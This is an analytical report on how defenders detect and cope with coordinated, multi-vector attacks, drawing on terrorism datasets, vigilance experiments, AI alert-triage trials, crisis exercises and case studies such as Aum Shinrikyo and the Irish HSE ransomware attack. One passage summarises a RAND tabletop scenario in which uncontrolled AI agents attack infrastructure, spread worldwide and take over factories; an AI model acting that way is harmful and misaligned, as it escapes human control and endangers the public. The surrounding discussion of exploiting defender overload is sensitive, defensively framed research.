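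Deloughery studied deaths in 2,851 attacks between 1998 and 2005, using a Tobit regression because deaths can't fall below zero and many attacks kill nobody. The regression controlled for region, year, type of attack, suicide missions and several features of the group, including its ideology and number of allies. Simultaneous campaigns killed 45 per cent more people than single attacks. Since a campaign contains at least two attacks, Deloughery concluded that deaths rise less than proportionally with the number of attacks, and that a group trying to kill as many people as possible over a year might do better to strike separately.

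That conclusion depends on what the 45 per cent applies to, which is ambiguous in the article. Deloughery describes the outcome as the number of people killed in each attack, but interprets the 45 per cent as applying to the whole campaign. If it applies to each attack, a campaign of two attacks would kill 2.9 times as many people as a single attack, and the conclusion would be reversed.

For success, Deloughery used 10,819 observations from ITERATE, covering 1968 to 2004, with success scored from 0 to 6. The result depends on how a campaign gets its score:

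- If it receives the score of its best component, coordination raises the odds of a higher score by 172 per cent.
- If it receives the average, rounded to a whole number, the increase is 46 per cent.
- If it receives the unrounded average, analysed with a Tobit model, there is no significant effect.

Deloughery calls the first two figures increases in the probability of success, but they are increases in the odds. A 50 per cent chance of success would rise to about 73 per cent in the first case and 59 per cent in the second.

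The attacks of 11 September 2001 show why the scoring method matters. ITERATE lists three of the four hijackings as successes and the one that crashed in Pennsylvania as a failure, so the operation gets the maximum score if it is judged by its best component but a lower score if its components are averaged.

Scoring a campaign by its best component gives it an advantage even if coordination does nothing. Two independent attempts, each with an even chance, produce at least one success 75 per cent of the time. This raises the odds of success from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, an increase of 200 per cent, which is larger than Deloughery's 172 per cent. The study gives little reason to think that simultaneous attacks gain anything beyond this benefit of backups in an OR node. Deloughery also points out that organisations tend to give harder tasks to their more capable members, so some of the benefit may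 come from the attackers' skill.

### Plots that never became attacks

These databases are poor evidence of how often plots are detected during preparation. The Global Terrorism Database leaves out plots that police stop before anyone attempts an attack, and it codes more than 90 per cent of its entries as successes. ITERATE has codes for attacks stopped in the planning stage, which is why Deloughery chose it to study success. But it draws on public information, and if police stop a plot before the plotters have chosen a date and targets, nobody can tell whether the attacks would have been simultaneous.

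START's jihadist data suggest that a list of attempts would miss most plots. Of the 114 plots whose progress the researchers could establish, 72 (63 per cent) never reached implementation. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, the abstract of a keynote lecture, describes launched attacks as "what is left after security services have done their job".

Losses on that scale could reverse a comparison between single and coordinated attacks. In an invented example, police stop 40 of 100 single plots and 70 of 100 coordinated ones before launch. Of the attacks that go ahead, 70 per cent of the single ones and 90 per cent of the coordinated ones succeed. A database of launched attacks would therefore show a higher success rate for coordinated attacks, even though 42 of the original 100 single plots succeeded and only 27 of the 100 coordinated ones did.

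Nobody knows whether the true rates follow this pattern. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2023) uses data on jihadism in Europe to show that the same research design can give different results when researchers count plots instead of attacks. Adjusting for the capability of each state's security services did not solve the problem. Deloughery's result is compatible with the exposure argument because it mainly describes plotters who had already got past the police.

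### How the authorities find out

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad from 1987 to 2010. Only 15 failed during an attempt. The plotters called off 9, and the cause of failure is unknown or disputed for 24. Police, intelligence services and other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, of which 89 were domestic.

Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted communications helped in 11 cases and chance encounters with police in 8, with some plots counted in more than one category. Dahl concludes that plots usually fail because somebody tells the authorities what the plotters are doing. According to Dahl, most plots do not fit the usual complaint that intelligence agencies hold the necessary information but fail to "connect the dots".

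The plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey was discovered because of a single errand. In January 2006 the plotters took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop and asked the staff to copy it onto a DVD. An employee watched it and, unsure what to do, talked to his family that night. The next day he told his managers and called the police. The FBI then placed two informants in the group and arrested six men in May 2007. The video had exposed everyone on it, so no analyst had to match a purchase with a phone record.

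If this is typical, adding together weak signals from several vectors matters less than one might expect from the exposure models, and the number of additional people who learn something about the plot matters more. A second vector that needs a specialist, a landlord and a courier adds three people who might talk, even if it leaves no suspicious invoices.

Accidents can also expose complex plots. In 1995 a group planning to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific started a fire in its Manila apartment, which drew the authorities there. Detecting other plots does require different agencies to combine what they know. Dahl describes how several kinds of intelligence, some from overseas, exposed Najibullah Zazi's plan for a coordinated attack on the New York subway. He suggests that plots with links abroad may be a newer and more dangerous pattern. The lesson of the DVD may not apply to attackers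 with such support.

Dahl acknowledges that he studied only failed plots. Tips and informants may be just as common around plots that succeed. If so, the figure of 66 out of 89 would reflect how American police work rather than what makes a plot fail.

Of the 121 jihadist plots in START's data, 15 succeeded completely and 10 in part. The authorities or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent. Surveillance was the main reason for 36 per cent of the foiled plots and informants for 29 per cent. The success rate is far below the 60 per cent in START's data on all kinds of extremists, which suggests that close monitoring helps to foil plots. An act that would go unnoticed in one movement may lead to an arrest in another that has many informants, so no single figure for the risk per act applies to all attackers.

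The plotters whom police catch may be the ones who were least likely to succeed. Gruenewald and colleagues report that informants were involved in 64 per cent of unsuccessful jihadist plots and undercover agents in 42 per cent. About 23 per cent of those plots included somebody who had travelled abroad to train or fight, compared with 38 per cent of the killings, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers doubt that the failed plotters and the killers were equally capable. If so, a high rate of foiled plots is weaker evidence that police would catch a competent group preparing several kinds of attack at once.

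These records contain little about saturation before an attack. Dahl quotes a report in *The Economist* that some security officials suspected al-Qaeda of flooding Britain with plots to overwhelm its defences. That would be a real example of the crowded terror queue, but it was only a suspicion, and Dahl mentions it mainly as a reason to be careful with lists of plots.

### Paris and the decline of coordinated attacks

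The attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015 were designed partly to overload the response. Alexandre Rodde, a French security analyst, reviewed them ten years later for the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy. Three teams of three men killed 130 people in the city and the suburb of Saint-Denis. The first team was to bomb the crowd outside the national football stadium in Saint-Denis to draw police away from Paris. The second was to confuse the police by striking several restaurants and bars in quick succession. The third was to attack the main target, the Bataclan concert hall.

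The diversion failed because traffic delayed the first team's arrival at the stadium. Its first bomb went off at 9:20 in the evening, four minutes before the second team opened fire, which left the police no time to be drawn toward the stadium. The restaurant shootings did cause confusion. Victims fled from the street corners, and emergency operators received many "ghost calls", reports that suggested more attacks than there were. Rodde credits disciplined operators and police radio users with sorting out the real locations. At the Bataclan, a police commissioner and his driver entered before the specialist units arrived and shot one of the attackers.

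So the attackers partly overloaded the response, though less than they had planned, and the part of the plan that depended on exact timing failed. Ninety people still died at the Bataclan, so it is hard to call the response a success. A single attacker can also create such confusion. In Las Vegas in 2017, ghost calls after a shooting by one man led to early rumours of a coordinated attack.

The aftermath shows that discovering one part of a campaign can fail to stop the rest, which is a reason not to assume high linkage. A tenth man, Salah Abdeslam, abandoned his explosive vest in Paris and fled to Brussels, where he helped plan another attack. Police arrested him before it happened, but the remaining members of the cell still bombed the city's airport and a metro station in March 2016, killing 32 people.

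Complex coordinated attacks have since become rare in the West. Rodde attributes this mainly to Islamic State losing its territory in Syria and Iraq, and with it much of its ability to organise them. Attackers in the West now more often act alone, using knives or vehicles. If the loss of territory fully explains the decline, we can learn little about detection from it, because fewer organisations were able to attempt complex attacks.

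Some evidence points to a broader cause. LSE's *Vulnerable targets, lone actors, and unsophisticated weaponry are increasingly common trends* (2017), a summary of research by Klein and colleagues, reports a similar move towards simple attacks among the American far right, which never depended on Islamic State. START's researchers suggest that the high failure rate of complicated plots may help to explain such a trend. Al-Qaeda had also tried to organise attacks in Europe modelled on the 2008 assault on Mumbai, and Western services made a number of arrests in the autumn of 2010. Security spending rose after Paris, so exposure, deterrence and the loss of a base all changed at about the same time, and we can't tell from the decline alone how much each contributed.

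Simple plans do not guarantee secrecy. CTC Sentinel (2025) examines 44 minors who had planned jihadist attacks in Europe since 2022 but were arrested before they could act. An attack at one location can also be very deadly. In March 2024, four gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow for 13 minutes and killed 149 people, more than all three teams in Paris combined. The fire the gunmen started caused most of the casualties.

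### Several targets, one vector

Most of the coordinated attacks in these records involved several teams or targets, but the same kind of weapon. The Paris attackers had rifles and explosive vests. Each additional target needed more men and equipment, but hardly any new expertise, and the teams could share suppliers and training.

Deloughery's study counts attacks as simultaneous only if they use the same method, which excludes combinations of methods by definition. If a group bombed a power station and broke into a hospital's computers on the same afternoon, the study would count the bombing as a single attack and the intrusion, if it appeared at all, as a separate one. START's 2016 figures cover the number of acts, people and days, but not how many attack vectors the acts involved.

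This difference could make a plot that combines vectors easier or harder to detect. Adding a computer intrusion to a pathogen attack would probably take more separate acts than adding another team with rifles, and the plotters might have to bring in outside specialists who could inform on them. But discovering one part of the plot would probably be less likely to expose the other. An FBI informant among a group's gunmen is fairly likely to hear about a second team of gunmen, but may never meet whoever is working on the pathogen.

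Groups that have seriously attempted several different vectors, such as Aum Shinrikyo, are too few to fill even one row of START's table.

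## Experiments and exercises on people under load

The queueing models wrongly assume that a backlog delays an analyst's work without making it worse, so that a real attack is as easy to recognise among a thousand false alarms as among ten. Two decades of psychologists' tests contradict that assumption.

### Rare targets

In a visual search experiment, people look through a long series of images for a target, such as a knife in a suitcase, that only some images contain. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people search much less accurately when targets are rare. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, people found about 93 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and about 70 per cent when 1 per cent did.

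Professionals make the same mistake. In the mammography study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians found cancers when half the cases had cancer, but missed the same cancers when 1 per cent did. The images were equally difficult in both conditions, and if anything the clinicians had more reason to concentrate in the 1 per cent condition, because they were apparently dealing with real patients.

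Traces of an attack are probably much rarer than 1 in 100. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

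One likely cause is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of images and blamed most of the misses on wandering attention. The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly worked, and this also made them raise more false alarms.

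The first strike of a combined attack might act like one of these bursts. People who had missed faint traces for months would suddenly expect an attack, so they would notice more real signs but also report more false ones. The "ghost calls" in Paris may be an example, though frightened witnesses are in a very different position from people looking at pictures of luggage.

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did a simulated clerical job and handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate, even though those participants had only three to catch. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", meaning that as filters stop more malicious email, people get worse at spotting the rest.

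So extra signals help the people who must read them, as long as the signals are real. Sawyer and Hancock describe the decline in accuracy as logarithmic, meaning each halving of the attack rate lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. A logarithmic curve through the two figures for Wolfe's experiment falls about 4 points per halving. If this curve holds, increasing the rate of real signals from 1 to 3 per cent would raise detection from 70 to about 76 per cent.

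An attacker who combines vectors does little to make defenders more alert, because the vectors leave different kinds of traces, mostly seen by different people. Three odd orders to a laboratory supplier, for example, don't make a hospital's network team more alert. Even one person watching for every kind of trace may not become much more alert. In one experiment in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target at once, one defined by colour and the other by orientation. The overall rate of targets stayed constant, but people missed more of whichever kind was rarer.

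However, the defenders lose little. In the earlier example of a campaign with 24 preparatory acts, the chance of discovery was 71 per cent. It would have been 74 per cent if all 24 had been of one kind and the watchers had improved as the curve predicts.

### False alarms

Real security teams also have to deal with alarms that are mostly false. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes a web application built to study this problem. Each simulated alarm reports logins to one account from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between them. Some alarms point to a stolen password, and others have innocent explanations, such as a phone that connects through its home country while its owner is abroad.

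*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports on 51 people recruited through computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office at an American university. Each judged 50 alarms and decided which to escalate to a senior analyst. For one group half the alarms were false, and for the other 86 per cent were, which is closer to the rate in real systems.

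| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that participants escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All judgements that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80 to 33 per cent occurred because the second group had far more false alarms to judge. The averages imply that the first group correctly dismissed about 72 per cent of its false alarms. If it had judged the second group's alarms equally well, it would have escalated five or six of the 7 real ones and about 12 of the 43 false ones, so only 31 per cent of its escalations would have been real. The second group's 33 per cent was slightly better than that, so its members judged about as well as the first group.

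The difference between 78 and 69 per cent was not statistically significant. That doesn't contradict the work on rare targets, because the logarithmic curve predicts a drop of only 7 or 8 points between these two rates, which an experiment on 51 people could easily fail to confirm.

People took an average of 21 seconds per alarm when most alarms were false, compared with 16 seconds when half were. They spent about four minutes for each real alarm they caught when most were false, and about 43 seconds when half were. Kaplan's queueing model assumes that the time needed to dismiss a false lead doesn't depend on how many others there are. If investigators behave like these participants, the model understates the damage that false leads do.

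The task lasted less than an hour, and the participants knew that their only job was to judge alarms, so it shows little about how well people judge alarms at the end of a night shift.

### AI that sorts the alerts

Software might avoid some of these problems because it doesn't get bored. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists an early Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot assistant, in which 149 novices worked about 26 per cent faster and were 7 per cent more accurate with the assistant.

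Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports a later Microsoft trial, also of the company's own product. The product is an AI agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to classify:

- A control group saw the emails in random order and had no AI.
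- An "aware" group saw the emails the AI considered malicious first, together with its verdicts and reasons.
- A "blind" group saw the emails in the AI's order but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

The AI had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono introduced errors by changing the verdict on certain emails and attaching a plausible explanation.

The headline result, that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assumes that the AI makes no errors and that analysts never look at the emails it clears. Bono also calculated a more pessimistic case, in which a fifth of emails are malicious, the AI catches 80 per cent of them, and 80 per cent of the emails it flags are malicious. The gain in that case is 3.1-fold. In both cases, more than four fifths of the gain comes from skipping the cleared emails.

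Speed did not clearly reduce accuracy. Analysts in the control group caught 79 per cent of malicious emails, and only 42 per cent of the emails they called malicious were. With an error-free AI, these figures were 88 and 100 per cent. With the 80 per cent AI, they were 70 and 88 per cent. The team with the 80 per cent AI therefore raised far fewer false alarms than the control group and may have missed somewhat more attacks, although the difference in misses was not statistically significant.

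When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict also missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people review what the AI has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. But the control group caught 83 per cent of the same emails, so a team could give analysts a random sample of cleared emails without showing them the verdict. This would take some time but reveal what the AI was missing. Such checks matter more if several organisations use the same AI, because an attack that gets past it at one may get past it at the others.

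Two studies from 2026 tested AI without human analysts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, classified 97 to 98 per cent of alerts correctly on two datasets and raised no false alarms. However, one dataset contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them despite its high overall accuracy.

The other study, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. It replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The agents had to decide for themselves what other records to search. Five common agent designs, all running on the same model, missed 40 to 70 per cent of the attack alerts.

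The agents often took an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. When their searches found no related activity, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. That would be a serious weakness against a multi-vector campaign, because an agent may find no records related to the first trace of a new vector. Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

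Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second agent with a separate context challenges it, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and passed 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people. It worked almost as well on a small open model, so a defender could run many copies cheaply.

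The test provides less evidence about unusual attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed requests to a web server. AIDA missed about seven alerts in total, and its overall score would still be excellent even if those included all five attack alerts from other rules.

Tsegai and colleagues' figures do give a rough idea of whether response capacity can keep up with a burst. They imply that AIDA forwards about 1 per cent of harmless alerts and 97 per cent of real ones. Recall the hospital team that can investigate 120 alerts a day and needed 48 days to clear the backlog of 960 left by two days with 500 extra alerts each. Suppose that the 100 alerts it normally receives each day are all harmless and that AIDA sorts everything first:

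- If the extra 500 a day are false alarms that AIDA handles like the others, it forwards about 6 or 7 alerts a day in total, and no backlog forms.
- If the extra 500 a day are real, it forwards about 486 a day. The backlog reaches about 730, but the team clears it in roughly six days, because it has almost nothing else to do.

AI sorting is therefore a much better defence against distraction than against a large number of real attacks. It still helps with real attacks because the team spends less time on false alarms. The calculation assumes that the attack hasn't disabled the AI and that each forwarded alert needs a separate investigation. The team can often investigate alerts from one intrusion together, and it would then recover sooner.

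Nobody in these studies had to cope with a sudden surge. Bono's analysts had a fixed queue of 25 emails. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) is a field study of an AI assistant in a university's security centre, where analysts chose when to use it. The evidence suggests that AI can multiply the number of alerts a team gets through, but the people who decide what to do about the real ones have had no comparable help.

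### Crisis exercises

Experimenters can count errors because they know which emails are malicious, and their participants can answer without anyone's permission. Crisis exercises instead give officials a problem with no agreed answer, and the officials may lack the information or authority to act. Exercises are a poor test of whether anyone would notice a warning, since the players already expect a crisis.

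RAND has run a series of these exercises on advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with a total of 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

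The players stalled over whom to respond to. They wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They couldn't do both, and more evidence that an attack had happened would not have helped them choose. They looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively, and they fell back on an official list of critical sectors.

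A second vector might have given those players another clue to the attacker's identity, but it might also have widened the list of suspects. They worried that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis, so they could not have assumed that two simultaneous attacks came from the same attacker.

Officials in Europe stalled at an earlier stage. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, which the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for when a run of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They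 also depended on the model's developer for information about how dangerous the model was.

Simultaneous disruptions can cross a threshold that each would have stayed under alone, but only if somebody has set one. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response to incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

A wargame at the National Defense University in Washington in May 2026 came closest to testing combined physical and biological threats. Sandra Roshonda Thomas, whose consulting firm hosted it, describes it in Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter. Military, industry and health specialists played five turns of a conflict with a major power. In the last turn, attacks hit airports in several American cities just as a biological incident began.

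Players could not deal with the military problem first and the outbreak second, because both needed the same airports, supplies and decision-makers. It was also unclear who was in charge of distributing medical supplies once the transport network was damaged. Thomas concludes that the defence, health and homeland security departments need a joint plan. These shared resources are the bottleneck that the overload argument requires, but the account comes from the game's organiser and contains no measurements, and the designers deliberately made the two crises interfere with each other.

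Other exercises have added disinformation. *Cyber Europe 2022* describes a two-day exercise in which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, combined manipulated laboratory results with an attack on hospital networks. More than 900 security experts took part. The lessons in ENISA's *Is the EU Healthcare Sector Cyber Healthy?* are mostly about ordinary capacity, such as the need for hospitals to give their security teams adequate budgets and test them regularly.

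Britain's Exercise Pegasus, a simulated pandemic with thousands of participants, also aimed to test the response to disinformation, according to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase on recovery would follow that summer and the government would publish its findings in the winter (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 15th January 2026*, 2026).

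*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. That request is sensible, but players in the cyberattack exercise had plenty of warning signs and still couldn't agree on how to respond.

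None of these exercises gave some groups a single attack and others a combined one, so we can't tell how much of the confusion came from the combination. Organisers could find out by giving half their groups an outbreak alone and the other half the same outbreak with a cyberattack, then timing how long each group takes to reach its first decision. Shenk and colleagues have already run one scenario ten times, so this comparison looks practical.

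## Case reports of attacks on several fronts

The players in those exercises expected a crisis and saw evidence chosen by the organisers, whereas real defenders have to pick out the evidence themselves. Reports on four attacks show how real defenders fared: the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995, a power cut in Ukraine in 2015, the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service in 2021 and the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. These cases can help show where a warning got lost, but not how often defenders catch such plans, because all four attacks succeeded.

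### Aum Shinrikyo and the expected raid

On 20 March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult had been working on both biological and chemical weapons since 1990. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the biological programme the most extensive uncovered outside a government, and concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

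Those failures also made the programme hard to detect, because doctors have nothing to report if a pathogen makes nobody ill. In the summer of 1993, people living near one of the cult's buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, but investigators established only years later that the cult had been trying to release anthrax there. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the biological programme has received far less attention than the chemical attacks, presumably in part because information is scarce. Much of the available information comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

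The chemical programme left much clearer signs. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto and killed seven people. Police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In July, people near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes, and in November police found chemical traces of sarin in the soil there. The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the discovery on 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack.

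By the end of 1994, some investigators had noticed the signals and had a good idea of what they meant. The lead time was nearly nine months from Matsumoto, or about four from the soil samples, but the police had not acted. The usual explanations are that several regional forces each held part of the case, and that police were wary of moving against a registered religious organisation.

The police eventually planned a large raid for 22 March. On the usual account, which Japanese courts accepted, the cult's leaders expected the raid and attacked two days earlier to disrupt it. The target fits this account, because the trains were converging on Kasumigaseki, the district where the police have their headquarters. The rushed production of the sarin fits it too. The cult had got rid of most of its sarin after the newspaper report, and the new batch it had to make in a hurry was impure.

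Detection therefore seems to have probably brought the attack forward but also weakened it, and the poor quality of the sarin probably saved many lives. The expected raid is a less convincing explanation of why the cult attacked at all, because the cult had already killed people in Matsumoto when no raid was imminent and had kept preparing through years of failure.

Simple arithmetic shows when a trigger of this kind should worry the police. Suppose that if they move against a plot, they have a chance r of stopping it before the plotters react, and that a hurried attack does a fraction f of the harm of a finished one. Let s be the chance that the finished attack would succeed if the police held back. Moving early makes things worse only if

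(1 − r) × f > s

If r is 50 per cent and f is 40 per cent, the left side is 20 per cent. The police should then act unless they think the plot would have less than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if they waited. For a group that has already carried out a deadly attack, s is presumably well above 20 per cent.

A multi-vector campaign complicates the decision because f depends on which vectors are ready. In the coastal city, the fake accounts and the hospital intrusion might be ready months before the pathogen. If police seize the accounts in the spring, the group can retaliate only with the intrusion. If police seize the accounts in the last week but miss the pathogen in the freezer, the group can release it that night. The linkage calculations assumed that any part of the plot the police miss continues as planned, which is too favorable to the defenders if a partial discovery makes the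 plotters hurry. A partial discovery may have hurried the Brussels bombers in 2016. They struck four days after police arrested Salah Abdeslam, and Belgian prosecutors later said the progress of the investigation had rushed them.

Aum never combined its chemical and biological weapons in one attack. Each served as a backup for the other, an OR node in Schneier's notation, and the chemical programme succeeded where the biological one failed. The only simultaneous actions came on the day of the attack, when five men struck five trains in the same rush hour. The emergency services therefore received calls from many stations and at first thought they were separate incidents.

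### The power cut in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders remotely switched off parts of the grid at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. These figures come from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing warnings. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), the official US account, draws on interviews with company staff. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

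The intruders had probably been inside for months. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary, puts the start of their reconnaissance about six months before the attack. In the original report, however, SANS and E-ISAC write only that weak security would have given the intruders the opportunity to stay for six months or more. They add that nobody had reported seeing any reconnaissance, but infer from how well coordinated the attack was that some took place.

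Either way, the companies had no usable warning. Judging from press reports, none of them continuously monitored the network that controlled the grid. The attack created many opportunities for detection, since the intruders had to enter three companies, learn how each one operated and prepare to strike them all together. But without continuous monitoring, adding a second and third company increased the risk of detection very little.

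Defenders might have linked the intrusions if anyone had been looking. The same malware turned up at all three companies, and the intruders had sent similar bait to many other Ukrainian organisations. A thorough investigation at any of these might have led to the rest, much as Hutchins and colleagues connected three intrusions through their common features. SANS and E-ISAC suggest that an attacker may prefer targets with similar systems and may also weigh the risk of discovery. These considerations conflict, because similar targets take less preparation but what defenders learn at one applies to the others.

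The intruders also attacked the companies' ability to respond. They disabled some of the operators' computers, deleted some of the records, and in one case flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the calls were meant to stop customers from reporting outages. A company whose screens aren't working depends on customers' reports to learn which areas are affected, so the flood of calls interfered with both detection and response.

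Even so, the power came back within hours. The outage at one company affected 30 substations and lasted three hours. At another it lasted six hours, according to Insurance Journal. The operators switched to manual control, which the intruders couldn't reach through a network. Engineers who can close switches by hand are a kind of spare capacity that the queueing models leave out. They can work without the computer system that extra analysts may still depend on.

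Attacking three companies at once left more people without power, but each company had its own operators, so the outage at one didn't obviously slow repairs at another. The combination that mattered was within each company, where operators lost the power supply and their tools at the same time. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack as minor on a national scale, because it affected few of Ukraine's consumers and ended quickly. According to Claims Journal (2016), however, the companies were still operating under constraints more than two months later, and they would have had less to fall back on if they had been attacked again in that period.

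### Ireland's health service

In the early hours of 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers across Ireland's public health service. They demanded almost $20 million, which the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the service, refused to pay. The HSE's board then commissioned PwC to review the attack. PwC's report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), is named after the ransomware and contains an unusually complete record of the warnings.

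The intruders got in on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious attachment. Several warnings followed:

| Date in 2021 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software flagged two tools common among ransomware gangs on the first infected computer | None; the software was set to record such tools without blocking them |
| 7 May | The software flagged one of these tools on six HSE servers | Nobody at the HSE noticed for five days |
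| 10 May | A hospital found suspicious activity and asked its security supplier about it | The supplier said the risk was low, and the hospital did not investigate |
| 12 May | The HSE's own supplier reported alerts on two servers | The HSE scanned the servers |
| 12 May, late evening | Another hospital told the HSE that intruders were in its network and seemed to be coming from the HSE | The HSE looked into it and concluded that the hospital was the source |
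| 13 May | The supplier reported unhandled alerts on at least 16 systems | The HSE's security team asked for servers to be restarted |

The first alert gave a lead time of 44 days, but that figure overstates the HSE's chance to respond. Investigators later found almost no trace of the intruders' activity between 1 April and 6 May, so an analyst would have had to act on one alert from one computer. More signs appeared from 7 May, when the HSE had a week left, and it had about 25 hours left after the hospital's message.

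Two organisations that received similar warnings largely escaped. One was the hospital that had warned the HSE. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, identifies it as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. The hospital called in outside experts, reset 4,500 passwords and blocked the intruders' access. The other was the Department of Health, whose monitoring company alerted it on 13 May. The department brought in specialists and installed protective software that day. When the intruders tried to encrypt its systems on 14 May, the software stopped them on the vast majority.

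PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread damage if it had responded in the same way. The comparison is not quite fair, because the HSE had over 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations and could hardly have protected them all in a day. But it could have disconnected its network quickly. On 14 May it decided to do so two hours and twenty minutes after the first hospital reported encrypted computers. On 13 May, however, disconnecting would have meant disrupting hospitals across the country because of a suspicion, and the HSE's staff had just persuaded themselves that the trouble came from somewhere else.

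The staff lacked the expertise to understand the alerts. PwC counted about 15 full-time posts in cybersecurity, two of them held by students, and found no procedure for escalating this kind of alert. The staff also failed to connect the hospital's message with the alerts from their own supplier, although both concerned the same intruders on connected networks. If defenders can miss such a link within one vector, they are unlikely to connect evidence from different vectors, such as a laboratory invoice and a login record, without help.

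The auditor compares the HSE with an international survey of organisations that had suffered data breaches. The HSE took 57 days to identify its breach, against an average of 207, and 130 days to contain it and recover, against an average of 70. It learned of the breach because the criminals had encrypted its files and left ransom notes. Time to detection is a poor measure of a defender in such cases, because it depends on when the attacker decides to stop hiding.

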